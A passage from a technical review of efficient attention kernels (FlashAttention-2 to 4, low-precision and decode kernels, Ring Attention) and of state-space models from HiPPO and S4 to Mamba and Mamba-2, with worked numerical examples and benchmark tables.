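The B200, from the Blackwell generation, has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s. Each of its processors performs 8,192 FLOPs of matrix multiplication per clock cycle, twice as many as on Hopper. But as on Hopper, each processor computes only 16 exponentials per cycle and reads only 128 bytes from shared memory, the part of SRAM that programmers control.

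In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculated the cycles needed to process a block of 128 queries and 128 keys with a head dimension of 128. In the forward pass, matrix multiplication and exponentials each take 1,024 cycles. In the backward pass, matrix multiplication takes 2,560 cycles and shared-memory traffic takes 3,328, so the tensor cores would have to wait for data even if the two overlapped perfectly.

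FlashAttention-4 speeds up the exponentials by computing 10–25% of them on ordinary arithmetic units. It splits 2ˣ into two factors, 2 to the whole part of x and 2 to the fractional part. The first only requires changing the exponent bits of a floating-point number, and the kernel approximates the second with a cubic polynomial. The polynomial's largest relative error is 0.00009, about 600 times that of the hardware unit that normally computes exponentials. However, the kernel then rounds the result to 16 bits, which by itself causes errors of up to 0.0039. Computing every exponential this way would use too many registers, the small stores that hold each thread's working values.

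The kernel also skips most of the rescaling in online softmax. It keeps the old maximum as its reference until a new score would make the exponentials more than 256 times larger. For example, if the scores are 1, 2 and 3, the values are 10, 20 and 30, and the first block holds the first two scores, the reference stays at 2. The sum becomes 0.368 + 1 + 2.718 = 4.086, and the output is (0.368 × 10 + 1 × 20 + 2.718 × 30) ÷ 4.086 = 25.75, the same as with rescaling.

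For the backward pass, FlashAttention-4 uses a Blackwell feature that lets two thread blocks carry out one multiplication together, each loading half of one input. That cuts the shared-memory time to 2,688 cycles, 5% more than the multiplications take.

FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 TFLOP/s and was up to 1.3 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, Nvidia's own library. Nvidia has since adopted many of its techniques, and Zadouri and colleagues write that newer versions of cuDNN perform about as well. Nvidia also doubled the rate at which the B300, a later Blackwell chip, computes exponentials.

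### Faster chips at the same share of peak

These are the best results in the three papers:

| Kernel | GPU | Precision | Best speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak | Speedup over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 16-bit | 230 | 73% | 1.7–3.0× FlashAttention |
| FlashAttention-2, unmodified | H100 | 16-bit | 335 | 34% | none given |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 16-bit | 740 | 75% | 1.5–2.0× FlashAttention-2 |
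| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 8-bit | almost 1,200 | about 60% | similar to cuDNN on long inputs |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 16-bit | 1,613 | 71% | up to 1.3× cuDNN 9.13, 2.7× Triton |

The 335 TFLOP/s figure covers both the forward and backward passes, while the other speeds are for the forward pass only. All are peak speeds, typically reached on long inputs. The papers' FLOP counts for the backward pass include recomputing attention scores, which is excluded from model FLOP utilisation.

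FlashAttention-2 roughly doubled the speed of attention on a chip that developers already had, the A100, which is a real gain on fixed hardware. FlashAttention-3's speedup was also measured on a single chip, the H100, but against a kernel written for the A100. Moving FlashAttention-2 to the H100 cut its share of peak throughput by about half, and FlashAttention-3 brought that share back to its A100 level.

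Between FlashAttention-2 on the A100 and FlashAttention-4 on the B200, achieved speed rose 7.0-fold and the chips' rated peak speed rose 7.2-fold. The later kernels were necessary to get this increase, but they added nothing beyond the hardware's gain. A forecaster who counts the chips' rated speeds and also counts the later kernels' speedups as algorithmic progress would count much of the improvement twice.

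### How much room is left on one chip

Since utilisation can't exceed 100%, no 16-bit kernel that does the same arithmetic can beat FlashAttention-4's best result on the B200 by more than a factor of 1.4. If attention could at most match ordinary matrix multiplication, which reaches 80–90% of peak, the limit would be a factor of 1.1 to 1.3.

Later attempts to speed up attention on the B200 have found gains of about this size. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 the source code of FlashAttention-4, Nvidia's documentation and a program that tested each new kernel for correctness and speed. The agent worked for seven days without human intervention, explored more than 500 ideas and saved 40 versions. Its best kernel reached 1,668 TFLOP/s, or 74% of peak. With a causal mask, it was 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than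 a recent version of cuDNN. Without a mask, it was 1.8–2.4% faster than cuDNN on long sequences, and on shorter ones the difference was within measurement noise.

The agent optimised its kernel on the same forward-pass settings that Chen and colleagues used for the final comparison, so gains on other settings could be smaller. As a partial check, they had the agent adapt the kernel to models in which several query heads share keys and values. This took about 30 minutes, and the adapted kernel was up to 7.0% faster than cuDNN. The same method produced a kernel for Gated DeltaNet, an alternative to standard attention, that was up to 4.1 times as fast as an existing open-source version. The difference suggests that gains on standard attention were small because experts had already spent years tuning it, not because the search was weak.

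*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) reports an average speedup of 7.3% over FlashAttention-4 across 24 settings. Its kernel mostly replaces the running maximum with a fixed number, which it subtracts from the scores, so it has no output to rescale. In the forward pass, the kernel was 13.0% faster without a causal mask and 1.5% slower with one. In the backward pass with a causal mask, it was 8.0% faster.

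16-bit attention seems to have a performance ceiling on any given chip, and by 2026 the best kernels were fairly close to it. A kernel's high utilisation doesn't necessarily carry over to the next chip. FlashAttention-2's utilisation, for example, fell to about 35% on the H100. New kernels can recover utilisation, but only up to the new chip's peak, so repeated rounds of this work don't produce an ever-growing efficiency factor.

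### Attention in 8 and 4 bits

Developers can raise a chip's peak speed by using numbers with fewer bits. The H100's peak doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, and the B200's rises from 2.25 to 9 PFLOP/s in 4-bit (1 PFLOP/s is 1,000 TFLOP/s). Not every chip has the necessary units. Singh notes, for example, that FlashAttention-3's 8-bit speedups aren't available on the A100.

Storing numbers in fewer bits also makes attention inexact. A few entries in queries and keys are often much larger than the rest, and when they share a scaling factor with small entries, the small ones lose most of their precision. In 8-bit mode, FlashAttention-3 uses a separate scaling factor for each block. It also multiplies queries and keys by the same random orthogonal matrix, which spreads out the large entries without changing the dot products. Shah and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 0.1% outliers and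 got a root-mean-square error of 0.0091, against 0.024 for a simpler 8-bit method. Without the random matrix, the error rose to 0.024. An error of 0.0091 is still almost 50 times that of 16-bit FlashAttention-3, and Shah and colleagues left the effect on large-scale training to future work.

On Blackwell, the fastest arithmetic doesn't give the fastest attention. Deng, Fang and Dong (2026), in *MpFA*, compared FlashAttention-4 in 16 bits with three versions that multiply queries by keys in 4 bits but differ in how they multiply attention weights by values. The times are for processing a prompt of 64K tokens:

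| Precision for weights × values | Speedup if only multiplication mattered | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 4.00× | 0.87× |
| 8-bit | 2.67× | 1.38× |
| 16-bit | 1.60× | 1.11× |

The all-4-bit version is slower than the 16-bit kernel because softmax produces the weights inside the kernel, so the kernel must find the largest weight in each group of 16, compute a scaling factor and move the results to another part of the chip. The version with 8-bit weights can leave them where they are. It cuts matrix multiplication from 1,024 cycles per block to 384, but total time falls only from 1,707 cycles to 1,235, so the tensor cores are busy for a smaller share of the time.

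Deng and colleagues reduce the error from large entries by subtracting the average query and key before rounding, then adding back the missing part of the scores. Across two models and five benchmark suites, this correction recovered 62.5% of the accuracy lost to low precision. The correction took about 2% of the kernel's time, compared with 19–23% for earlier ways of adding it.

Hu (2026), in *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4*, used 4-bit arithmetic throughout and reached up to 2.13 times the throughput of 16-bit attention. His kernel converts scores directly into one of the eight magnitudes that the 4-bit format can represent, instead of computing precise exponentials and rounding them. But he measured this on favourable input sizes, without a causal mask and with queries, keys and values already in 4-bit form, so his result doesn't contradict the slowdown that Deng and colleagues found.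 In a separate test with artificial scores, his 4-bit format for attention weights and values rounded about 4% of the total weight to zero and changed the output by about 15%.

This format works less well for training. Every run in which Hu used it for weights and values diverged (became unstable), and he went back to 8 bits for both. A complete training step for an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU then ran at most 1.14 times as fast as in 16 bits.

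Training also requires the forward and backward passes to sum over different dimensions of the same matrix. The hardware expects scaling factors to follow the dimension it sums over, so a kernel would normally need two low-precision copies of the matrix. *FLAMIA* (2026) describes a way to keep only one, by sharing a scaling factor across 32 consecutive tokens and the whole head dimension. In language models, however, this sharing means that a large entry in a later token can change how the kernel rounds an earlier token, which is supposed to be independent of later ones.

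Like other kernel speedups, the speedup from low precision doesn't raise a FLOP-based compute-equivalent gain, but any resulting loss of accuracy lowers it.

### Kernels for decode

In decode, each sequence has only one new query per head, so there are no blocks of queries to distribute across processors. In Llama 3.1 8B, groups of four query heads share keys and values, so each layer has eight sets of them. If each set goes to one processor, a single user keeps 8 of the B200's 148 processors busy, too few to use its full memory bandwidth. The tensor cores are also a poor fit, because they work on 128 rows at a time and each set has only four queries.

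Flash-Decoding, a 2023 extension of FlashAttention, splits the KV cache into pieces by position in the text. Each processor computes attention over one piece and returns a partial output with its maximum and sum, and a short final step combines them as in online softmax. Splitting each of the eight sets into 18 pieces gives 144 units of work. The FLOPs and the amount of cache to read barely change, but the chip can read many pieces at once.

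PagedAttention, also from 2023 and the basis of the serving software vLLM, reduces wasted memory. Answer lengths aren't known in advance, so earlier software often reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the longest possible text. A conversation that ends after 8,192 tokens fills only a sixteenth of the space reserved for 131,072. PagedAttention divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the text grows. With blocks of 16 tokens, for example, at most 15 token slots per sequence stay empty. Looking up each block's location can slow the attention kernel slightly, but the chip can serve more users at once, and each parameter it loads is used for more of them.

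Decode also benefits more from low precision than prefill does. Deng and colleagues store keys in 4 bits and values in 8, which makes the cache 2.56 times smaller. For contexts of 8K to 128K tokens, their decode kernel was on average 2.08 times as fast as 16-bit FlashAttention-4 with a split cache. The speedup in prefill was only about 1.3 times. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B with FlashAttention-4 at 128K tokens, attention took up 91% of GPU time in decode, so such a gain applies to most of the generation time.

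The headline result, 2.81 times the output of FlashAttention-4 in a complete serving system, is larger than either kernel speedup. A weaker baseline may explain this, since FlashAttention-4's split-cache mode doesn't work with CUDA graphs, which serving software uses to launch kernels quickly. The gain was 6% over FlashInfer, an 8-bit kernel library that supports both.

### One sequence on many chips

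Even with FlashAttention, a very long sequence doesn't fit on a single chip. Ring Attention, from 2023, splits the sequence across chips connected in a ring. Each chip keeps its own queries and computes their attention over the keys and values it currently holds, while it passes these on to the next chip and receives another set from the previous one. The chips combine the partial results with online softmax. Once the keys and values have gone all the way round the ring, every query has attended to the whole sequence.

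The transfers add no time if each takes less time than the computation it overlaps with. For a section of c tokens and a head dimension of d, a chip performs 4c²d FLOPs per head in each step and sends 4cd bytes, or c FLOPs per byte, assuming 16-bit numbers and separate keys and values for every head. H100s in the same server can send each other about 450 GB per second, so at peak speed each needs a section of at least 2,200 tokens. Over a network with 50 GB per second, each needs about 20,000.

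A causal mask makes the work uneven across chips. The chip with the start of the text can skip nearly all the keys it receives, but the chip with the end can't skip any, and the others have to wait for it. The ring takes almost twice as long as it would if the work were divided evenly. Striped Attention, a variant, largely solves this by giving each chip tokens from throughout the text. Neither version reduces the total arithmetic, but both let developers train on contexts too long for a single chip to hold.

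## 2020 to 2023: state-space models, from S4 to Mamba

Even with faster kernels, attention's arithmetic grows with n² and its KV cache grows with every token. State-space models (SSMs) avoid both by keeping a state of fixed size, which they update as each token arrives. They did well on audio and images, but until 2023 they did worse than transformers on text, largely because they updated the state in the same way for every token. Mamba, an SSM from December 2023, makes the update depend on the token. At sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters, it predicted text about as well as a strong transformer.

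### One equation, two calculations

SSMs come from control theory, where they describe systems that change continuously over time. For a single input signal x, the equations are

h′ = Ah + Bx
y = Ch

where h is the state, a list of N numbers, h′ is its rate of change, and y is the output. A determines how the state changes on its own, B how the input enters it, and C how the layer reads the output from it. The layer learns all three. It runs a separate SSM for each channel, meaning each entry of the token vectors, and then mixes the channels with an ordinary matrix multiplication.

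Text arrives as separate tokens, so the layer also needs a step size Δ. The usual rule, called zero-order hold, assumes that the input stays constant for a time Δ and solves the equation exactly over that interval:

h_t = Āh_{t−1} + B̄x_t, with Ā = exp(ΔA) and B̄ = (ΔA)⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − I) · ΔB

Take a state of one number with A = −1, B = 1, C = 2 and Δ = 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. Then Ā is e^(−0.693) = 0.5, and B̄ is also 0.5, so each step halves the old state and adds half the input. For the inputs 4, 2 and 6, starting from a state of zero:

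- First token: h = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, so y = 4.
- Second token: h = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so y = 4.
- Third token: h = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 6 = 4, so y = 8.

This recurrence suits text generation because the model needs only the previous state and the new token, so the time and memory per token stay the same however long the text gets. But it is slow in training, because each step depends on the result of the one before.

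Writing out the recurrence gives a second way to calculate the same outputs:

y_t = CB̄x_t + CĀB̄x_{t−1} + CĀ²B̄x_{t−2} + …

In the example the coefficients are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the third output is 1 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 8, as before. Sliding this list of coefficients, called a filter, along the whole input is a convolution. It computes all the outputs in parallel, and with the fast Fourier transform (FFT) the work grows as n log n.

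The two calculations agree only if A, B, C and Δ are the same for every token. The weight of an earlier token then depends only on how far back it is, while in attention it depends on what the token contains.

### HiPPO: what the state should remember

In the example, the weight of a token falls below a millionth of its original value after 20 steps. *HiPPO* (Gu, Dao and colleagues, 2020) showed how a state could retain more. It treats the input so far as a curve, and the state holds the N coefficients of the polynomial that best fits that curve. These coefficients follow an equation of the same form as an SSM, with specific matrices A and B, so a model can update them with each new input without storing earlier inputs.

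The version called HiPPO-LegS gives equal importance to the entire past. With one coefficient, the best fit is a constant, and the update after the k-th input x_k is

c_{k+1} = (1 − 1/k)c_k + x_k/k

which is the running average. For 4, 2 and 6 it gives 4, 3 and 4. A second coefficient adds a straight-line trend, a third adds curvature, and so on. On a task that requires classifying handwritten digits from pixels in scrambled order, a recurrent network with HiPPO-LegS reached 98.3% accuracy, over a point more than the best earlier recurrent network.

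The factor 1/k changes at every step, which would rule out the convolution, so later SSMs kept HiPPO's matrix but dropped this factor. In one, the Linear State Space Layer (LSSL), replacing a random A with the HiPPO matrix raised accuracy on unscrambled digits from 60% to 98%.

### S4 makes the filter affordable

LSSL required too much computation for general use. Computing its filter took about N²n operations, because it meant multiplying by Ā repeatedly. If A were diagonal, its powers would be powers of N separate numbers. A change of coordinates makes the HiPPO matrix diagonal, but it involves numbers as large as 2^(4N/3). For a state of 64 numbers, that is about 5 × 10²⁵, so rounding errors would ruin the result.

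Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, solved this problem with a model called S4. It computes the filter in four steps:

1. Split the HiPPO matrix into a part that software can diagonalise without large rounding errors and a simple correction, the product of one column and one row.
2. Compute the filter's Fourier transform instead of the filter itself. This replaces the long series of matrix powers with one matrix inverse per frequency.
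3. Invert the diagonal part, which is easy, and adjust for the correction with a standard formula, the Woodbury identity.
4. Recover the filter with an inverse FFT.

The computation then grows roughly with N + n. For a layer of dimension 512, a training step took 4.75 milliseconds, compared with 140.7 for LSSL, and memory use fell from 13,140 MB to 33.5 MB.

S4 was the first model to solve Path-X, the Long Range Arena task that all of Tay and colleagues' transformers had failed. Gu and colleagues give its accuracy as 88% in the text of their paper and 96% in their results table. Such results depended heavily on HiPPO's matrix. On images read pixel by pixel, small SSMs with different starting matrices all learned the training set perfectly, but their accuracy on new images differed by more than 15 percentage points.

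S4 came close to a transformer on text, with a perplexity of 20.95 on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, compared with 20.51 for a transformer of the same size (249 million parameters). It also generated text 60 times as fast, at 48,000 tokens per second instead of 800. However, the paper's formula for the compute that attention needs assumes that a transformer has no KV cache and so recomputes the entire context for each new token. If the transformer in the speed test also did this, S4's speed advantage over one with a cache would be much smaller.

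### Diagonal models

In 2022 researchers found they could leave out S4's correction. According to *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces* (2022), under mild conditions every SSM has a diagonal counterpart with the same filter. The numbers in a diagonal state don't affect one another. Each decays at its own rate, following a recurrence like the one in the three-token example, and the filter is a weighted sum of these N decays. Most of these models use complex numbers, so the terms can oscillate as they decay.

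*On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (2022) introduced S4D, a diagonal model meant to be as effective as S4 but much easier to implement. One variant keeps the diagonal part of the HiPPO matrix and drops the correction, as *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025) explains. The control-theory overview *State Space Models as Foundation Models* (2024) notes that the discretisation formula also takes little compute when the matrix A is diagonal.

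Gupta, Mehta and Berant (2022), in *Simplifying and Understanding State Space Models with Diagonal Linear RNNs*, dropped the continuous equation, learned the decay factors directly, and matched S4 on Long Range Arena. They also found that a single layer learned to shift an input of half a million numbers by a fixed distance but failed when the distance depended on the input. Models of this kind apply the same filters to every input, so they can't choose a different shift for each one.

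### The recall tasks behind H3

Language often requires this kind of dependence on content. If the first half of a name reappears later in a text, a model should be able to supply the second half. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested this with two artificial tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears once within a sequence of random letters and again at the end, and the model must produce the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and must answer "2".

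Existing SSMs did poorly on both tasks, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer called H3 that solves them. Like attention, H3 computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It then combines two SSMs:

1. A "shift" SSM remembers the last few keys, so the key for "a" is still available when "2" arrives.
2. H3 multiplies the remembered key by the new value, which links "a" to "2".
3. A diagonal SSM stores the product for the rest of the sequence.
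4. When "a" returns, H3 multiplies the stored information by the query for "a", which lets the "2" through.

The recall scores below are for two-layer models. Random guessing would score 5% and 25%. The perplexities are for models with about 125 million parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens of web text.

| Model | Induction head | Associative recall | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
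| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer on both recall tasks and real text. Replacing two of its twelve layers with attention lowered its perplexity to 19.6, below the transformer's. This was an early sign that the two kinds of layer complement each other.

Fu and colleagues also made SSMs run faster on GPUs, as FlashAttention had done for attention. SSMs needed fewer FLOPs than transformers on long inputs but often ran more slowly, because standard FFT software sends intermediate results to HBM and can't use tensor cores. Their kernel, FlashConv, keeps those results in SRAM and rewrites the FFT as a series of small matrix multiplications, which takes more FLOPs but less time. S4 with FlashConv ran 5.8 times as fast as a standard transformer on Long Range Arena, up from 2.9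 times without it.

### Mamba: an update that depends on the token

Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, removed the restriction that the parameters must be the same for every token. A Mamba layer uses small learned matrices to compute Δ, B and C from the current token's vector. A stays fixed, but the state's decay rate still changes from token to token because Ā = exp(ΔA). Gu and Dao call this dependence on the current token "selection", and an SSM with this property is a selective SSM.

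The simplest case is a state of one number with A = −1 and B = 1. The layer computes a score z from the token and sets Δ = ln(1 + e^z), which is always positive. The update then becomes

g_t = 1/(1 + e^(−z_t))
h_t = (1 − g_t)h_{t−1} + g_t x_t

where g, between 0 and 1, works as a gate. A gate near 1 replaces the state with the current input, and a gate near 0 keeps the state and ignores the input. Older recurrent networks used gates of the same form. If z is always 0, then Δ is 0.693 and g is 0.5, which gives the fixed update from the three-token example.

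Suppose a sequence contains one marked token, with a value of 8, among filler tokens with values of 3, 5 and 2. The model has learned to give the marked token a score of 5 and filler a score of −5. The last column shows the state with a gate fixed at 0.5.

| Token | Value | Δ | Gate | State with selection | State without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler | 3 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 1.50 |
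| Marked | 8 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 7.95 | 4.75 |
| Filler | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 7.93 | 4.88 |
| Filler | 2 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 7.89 | 3.44 |

With selection, the final state is almost exactly the marked value. Without it, the marked token contributes only 1.00 of the final 3.44, and that share depends on the token's position. To keep the value through thousands of filler tokens, the model would have to close the gate further. A score of −12, for example, preserves about 97.5% of the state over 4,096 tokens.

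Gu and Dao tested this ability with Selective Copying, in which a model must reproduce 16 tokens scattered at random through a sequence of 4,096. S4 scored 18.3%, and adding selection raised its score to 97.0%. Putting S4 inside an H3 block raised it only to 57.0%. H3's multiplications let a model compare tokens, but they don't let the state skip over filler. On an induction-head task, a Mamba model trained on sequences of 256 tokens still answered perfectly on sequences of about a million, while no other model worked beyond twice its training length.

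Selection also improved the prediction of real text. In Mamba models with about 350 million parameters, perplexity was 10.93 with fixed Δ, B and C, 9.81 with only Δ selective, and 8.71 with all three selective. Increasing the state size N from 1 to 16 lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 when B and C were selective, but only from 9.88 to 9.81 when they were fixed. The larger state added about 1% to the parameter count.

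The advantage of selection depends on the type of data. On raw audio, it made Mamba considerably worse. Gu and Dao attribute this to the smoothness of sound waves, which suits a fixed update.

### The scan replaces the convolution

With selection, the weight of an earlier token depends on every token after it, so there is no fixed filter and the model can't use the convolution. It has to compute the recurrence directly, without working through the sequence one token at a time.

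A parallel scan makes this possible. Each step of the recurrence multiplies the state by a number a and adds a number b. Two steps in a row can be combined into one step of the same form, which multiplies the state by a₂a₁ and adds a₂b₁ + b₂. In the three-token example, the second step is (0.5, 1) and the third is (0.5, 3), which combine into (0.25, 3.5). Applied to the first state, 2, the combined step gives 0.25 × 2 + 3.5 = 4, the correct third state. A GPU can combine many neighbouring pairs at once, then combine the results in the same way, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of n. The values of a can differ from token to token, as selection requires.

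*Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) had already used parallel scans in its model, S5, which averaged 87.4% on Long Range Arena. S5 used one SSM for all channels instead of one per channel. According to Gu and Dao, this made its state smaller, which kept the scan practical. Mamba keeps a separate state for each channel, so its scan handles far more data. With an inner width of 5,120 and N = 16, the states for 2,048 tokens contain 168 million numbers per layer, 16 times as many as the input to the SSM. At two bytes each, they take up 336 MB, and an ordinary scan would write them to HBM and read them back.

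Mamba's kernel avoids this traffic in much the same way as FlashAttention. It loads Δ, A, B, C and the input into SRAM, discretises A and B, runs the scan there, multiplies the states by C and writes only the outputs to HBM. If a sequence doesn't fit in SRAM, the kernel processes it in chunks and passes the last state of each chunk to the next. For the backward pass, it recomputes the states instead of storing them.

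On an A100, this kernel was 20 to 40 times as fast as a standard scan in PyTorch. It was faster than FlashAttention-2 beyond about 2,000 tokens, and up to 7 times as fast at 32,000. These timings cover only the scan and the attention operation, not the large matrix multiplications around them. The scan doesn't use tensor cores, which Mamba's successors addressed by computing the recurrence with matrix multiplications.

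### State size and cache size

At a width of 2,560, Mamba first expands each token vector to an inner width of 5,120. With 16 state numbers per channel, each layer stores 5,120 × 16 = 81,920 numbers, regardless of how much text it has read. A layer of full multi-head attention with the same width adds a key and a value of 2,560 numbers each for every token, or 5,120 in total. Its cache therefore becomes larger than Mamba's state after 16 tokens. (This leaves out the few recent inputs that Mamba keeps for a short convolution, which also take a fixed amount of memory.)

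For whole models the break-even point is 32 tokens, because a transformer layer has a feed-forward network as well as attention, and it takes two Mamba layers to match its parameters. Here are the totals at two bytes per number for 64 Mamba layers and 32 transformer layers of this width, each about 2.7 billion parameters:

| Context | Mamba state | KV cache | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 10.5 MB | 10.5 MB | 1 |
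| 2,048 tokens | 10.5 MB | 671 MB | 64 |
| 131,072 tokens | 10.5 MB | 42.9 GB | 4,096 |

If the transformer had a quarter as many KV heads, the break-even point would be 128 tokens and all the ratios would be four times smaller.

The memory saving applies to generation, not training. With 2,048 tokens per sequence and 32 sequences per batch, a Mamba model with 125 million parameters needed 38.2 GB of memory to train, compared with 34.5 GB for a similar transformer using FlashAttention-2. FlashAttention had already removed the part of a transformer's training memory that grows with the square of the sequence length.

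A small state also can't hold everything a cache does. Mamba has to select what to keep before it processes the later text that determines what is needed, which hurt recall when researchers tested larger models.

### How well Mamba predicted text

Gu and Dao first compared architectures at equal size and with equal training data, using models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 2.5 to 26 billion tokens from the Pile, a public text collection. Their strongest baseline, Transformer++, used the improved components and training settings of Google's PaLM and Meta's LLaMA. Mamba was the first attention-free model to match it, and did best relative to it at the longer of the two context lengths they tested, 8,000 tokens.

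They then trained larger Mamba models on 300 billion tokens and compared them with published models. Pythia, a family of transformers, and RWKV, a family of recurrent models, used the same data, tokenizer and number of training tokens as Mamba. Accuracy is the average over six tests of language understanding and common sense, with no examples in the prompt.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity on the Pile | Average accuracy |
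|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1.4 billion | 6.80 | 59.7% |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 7.51 | 55.2% |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 6.73 | 59.1% |
| Mamba | 2.8 billion | 6.22 | 63.3% |
| RWKV | 3 billion | 7.00 | 59.6% |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 6.51 | 61.7% |
| RWKV | 7.4 billion | 6.31 | 62.5% |

Mamba with 1.4 billion parameters roughly matched Pythia with 2.8 billion. Both were trained on the same number of tokens, so Pythia used about twice the compute, and Mamba's compute-equivalent gain over Pythia is about 2. But its gain over Transformer++ is only about 1, because Mamba just matched it at equal size and data. The table doesn't include a Transformer++ trained on 300 billion tokens, so we can't tell from it how much of the advantage over Pythia comes from the architecture. In a separate test, the improved training settings alone made Hyena, another attention-free model, much better.

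Mamba's compute grows more slowly with context length than a transformer's, but this hardly affects these comparisons, because attention adds only about 7% to a transformer's FLOPs at a width of 2,560 and a context of 2,048 tokens.

These models were also small. The largest took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train, less than 1/600 of the compute that Reflection AI later used for Beam. Gu and Dao left open whether Mamba would still compare well at 7 billion parameters or more.

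### Inference throughput

Mamba generated text 4 to 5 times as fast as a transformer of similar size. Gu and Dao measured this on one A100 with 80 GB of memory, using prompts of 2,048 tokens and answers of 128. They compared a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba with a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, and an untrained 6.9-billion-parameter Mamba with a 6.7-billion-parameter transformer. An untrained model is adequate for a speed test because parameter values don't affect the amount of computation. The larger Mamba was also faster than the 1.3-billion-parameter transformer.

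Most of the gain came from serving more sequences at once. A GPT-3-style transformer with 6.7 billion parameters has 32 layers with a width of 4,096, so its cache for 2,176 tokens takes up 1.14 GB. An 80 GB chip that also holds the model's 13.4 GB of parameters has room for at most 58 such caches. Mamba's state for one sequence takes up about 17 MB, so thousands would fit in the same space.

The baseline was the standard transformer implementation in the Hugging Face library, with full multi-head attention. The advantage at this prompt length would probably be smaller against a transformer with fewer KV heads and serving software such as vLLM. It should increase at longer contexts, as the transformer's cache grows.

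## 2024 to 2026: recurrent layers built from matrix multiplication

Mamba's scan can't use the GPU's tensor cores, which on an H100 are about 15 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III*, a blog post on Mamba's successor, gives this as the reason Mamba typically kept only 16 state numbers per channel. The solution came from a 2020 form of attention that turned out to be almost the same calculation as an SSM.

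### Linear attention

Performer applied a function φ to queries and keys so that it could multiply keys by values first, which avoids the n × n table of scores. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) used the same reordering but didn't try to approximate softmax. Matching softmax exactly would require φ to output infinitely long vectors. The paper's φ turns each entry x into x + 1 if x is positive and into eˣ otherwise, which keeps all weights positive.

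Leaving out φ and the division by the sum of the weights, the reordering is

(QKᵀ)V = Q(KᵀV)

With a causal mask, KᵀV has to change from token to token, so Katharopoulos and colleagues compute it as a running sum. Each token adds the product of its key and its value to a state S, and its query then reads from S:

S_t = S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ
y_t = S_tᵀ q_t

This is a recurrent network with a state of fixed size. Suppose the first token has the key (1, 0) and the value 10, and the second has the key (0.6, 0.8), the value 20 and the query (1, 0). In attention without softmax, the second token's scores are 1 for the first token and 0.6 for itself, so its output is 1 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22. In the recurrent form, the state is (10, 0) after the first token and (10, 0) + (12, 16) = (22, 16) after the second, and the dot product of the query with this state is also 22.

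Katharopoulos and colleagues report generating very long sequences up to 4,000 times as fast as a standard transformer. Much of that speedup probably comes from the baseline, since they describe a transformer whose computation per token grows with the square of the length so far. With a KV cache, computation per token grows only linearly with length.

### State-space duality

Linear attention never forgets anything, so old information piles up in the state. Multiplying the state by a decay factor a_t between 0 and 1 before each addition solves this problem:

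S_t = a_t S_{t−1} + k_t v_tᵀ

This is a selective SSM in which the key serves as B, the query as C and the value as the input x. If a is 0.5 at the second token in the example, the state becomes (5, 0) + (12, 16) = (17, 16), and the output is 17.

Attention can produce the same result. The weight of token j on token i is the dot product of query and key, multiplied by every decay factor between them, a_i × … × a_{j+1}. For all tokens at once,

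Y = (L ∘ QKᵀ)V

where L is a table of these products, with zeros for later tokens, and ∘ multiplies two tables entry by entry. In the example the weights are 0.5 × 1 and 0.6, which again give 0.5 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 17. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, call this equivalence state-space duality and base Mamba-2 on it. It holds for attention without softmax, so ordinary transformers are not SSMs, despite the paper's title.

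The duality requires a restriction on how the state decays. The original Mamba lets each number in the state decay at its own rate, so the decay can't be separated from the dot product. Mamba-2 instead uses one decay factor for a whole attention-style head of 64 or 128 channels. Dao and Gu accept a slight loss of expressive power in exchange for faster training.

They also tested whether a layer of this kind benefits from resembling softmax attention. In models with about 130 million parameters, Performer's φ gave a perplexity of 12.21, compared with 11.58 without φ.

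### The chunked algorithm

The recurrent form needs few FLOPs but can't use tensor cores, while the attention form can use them but needs n² scores. Mamba-2 combines the two by cutting the sequence into chunks. Take a state of one number, a constant decay of 0.5 and additions of 2, 1, 3 and 2. Computed token by token, the states are 2, 2, 4 and 4. With chunks of two tokens, the algorithm works as follows:

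1. Use the attention form inside each chunk, as if the state before it were zero. This gives 2 and 2 for the first chunk, and 3 and 3.5 for the second.
2. Compute the state that each chunk would leave behind if it started from zero, here 2 and 3.5.
3. Pass the states along with a short recurrence over chunks. The true final state is 0.25 × 2 + 3.5 = 4.
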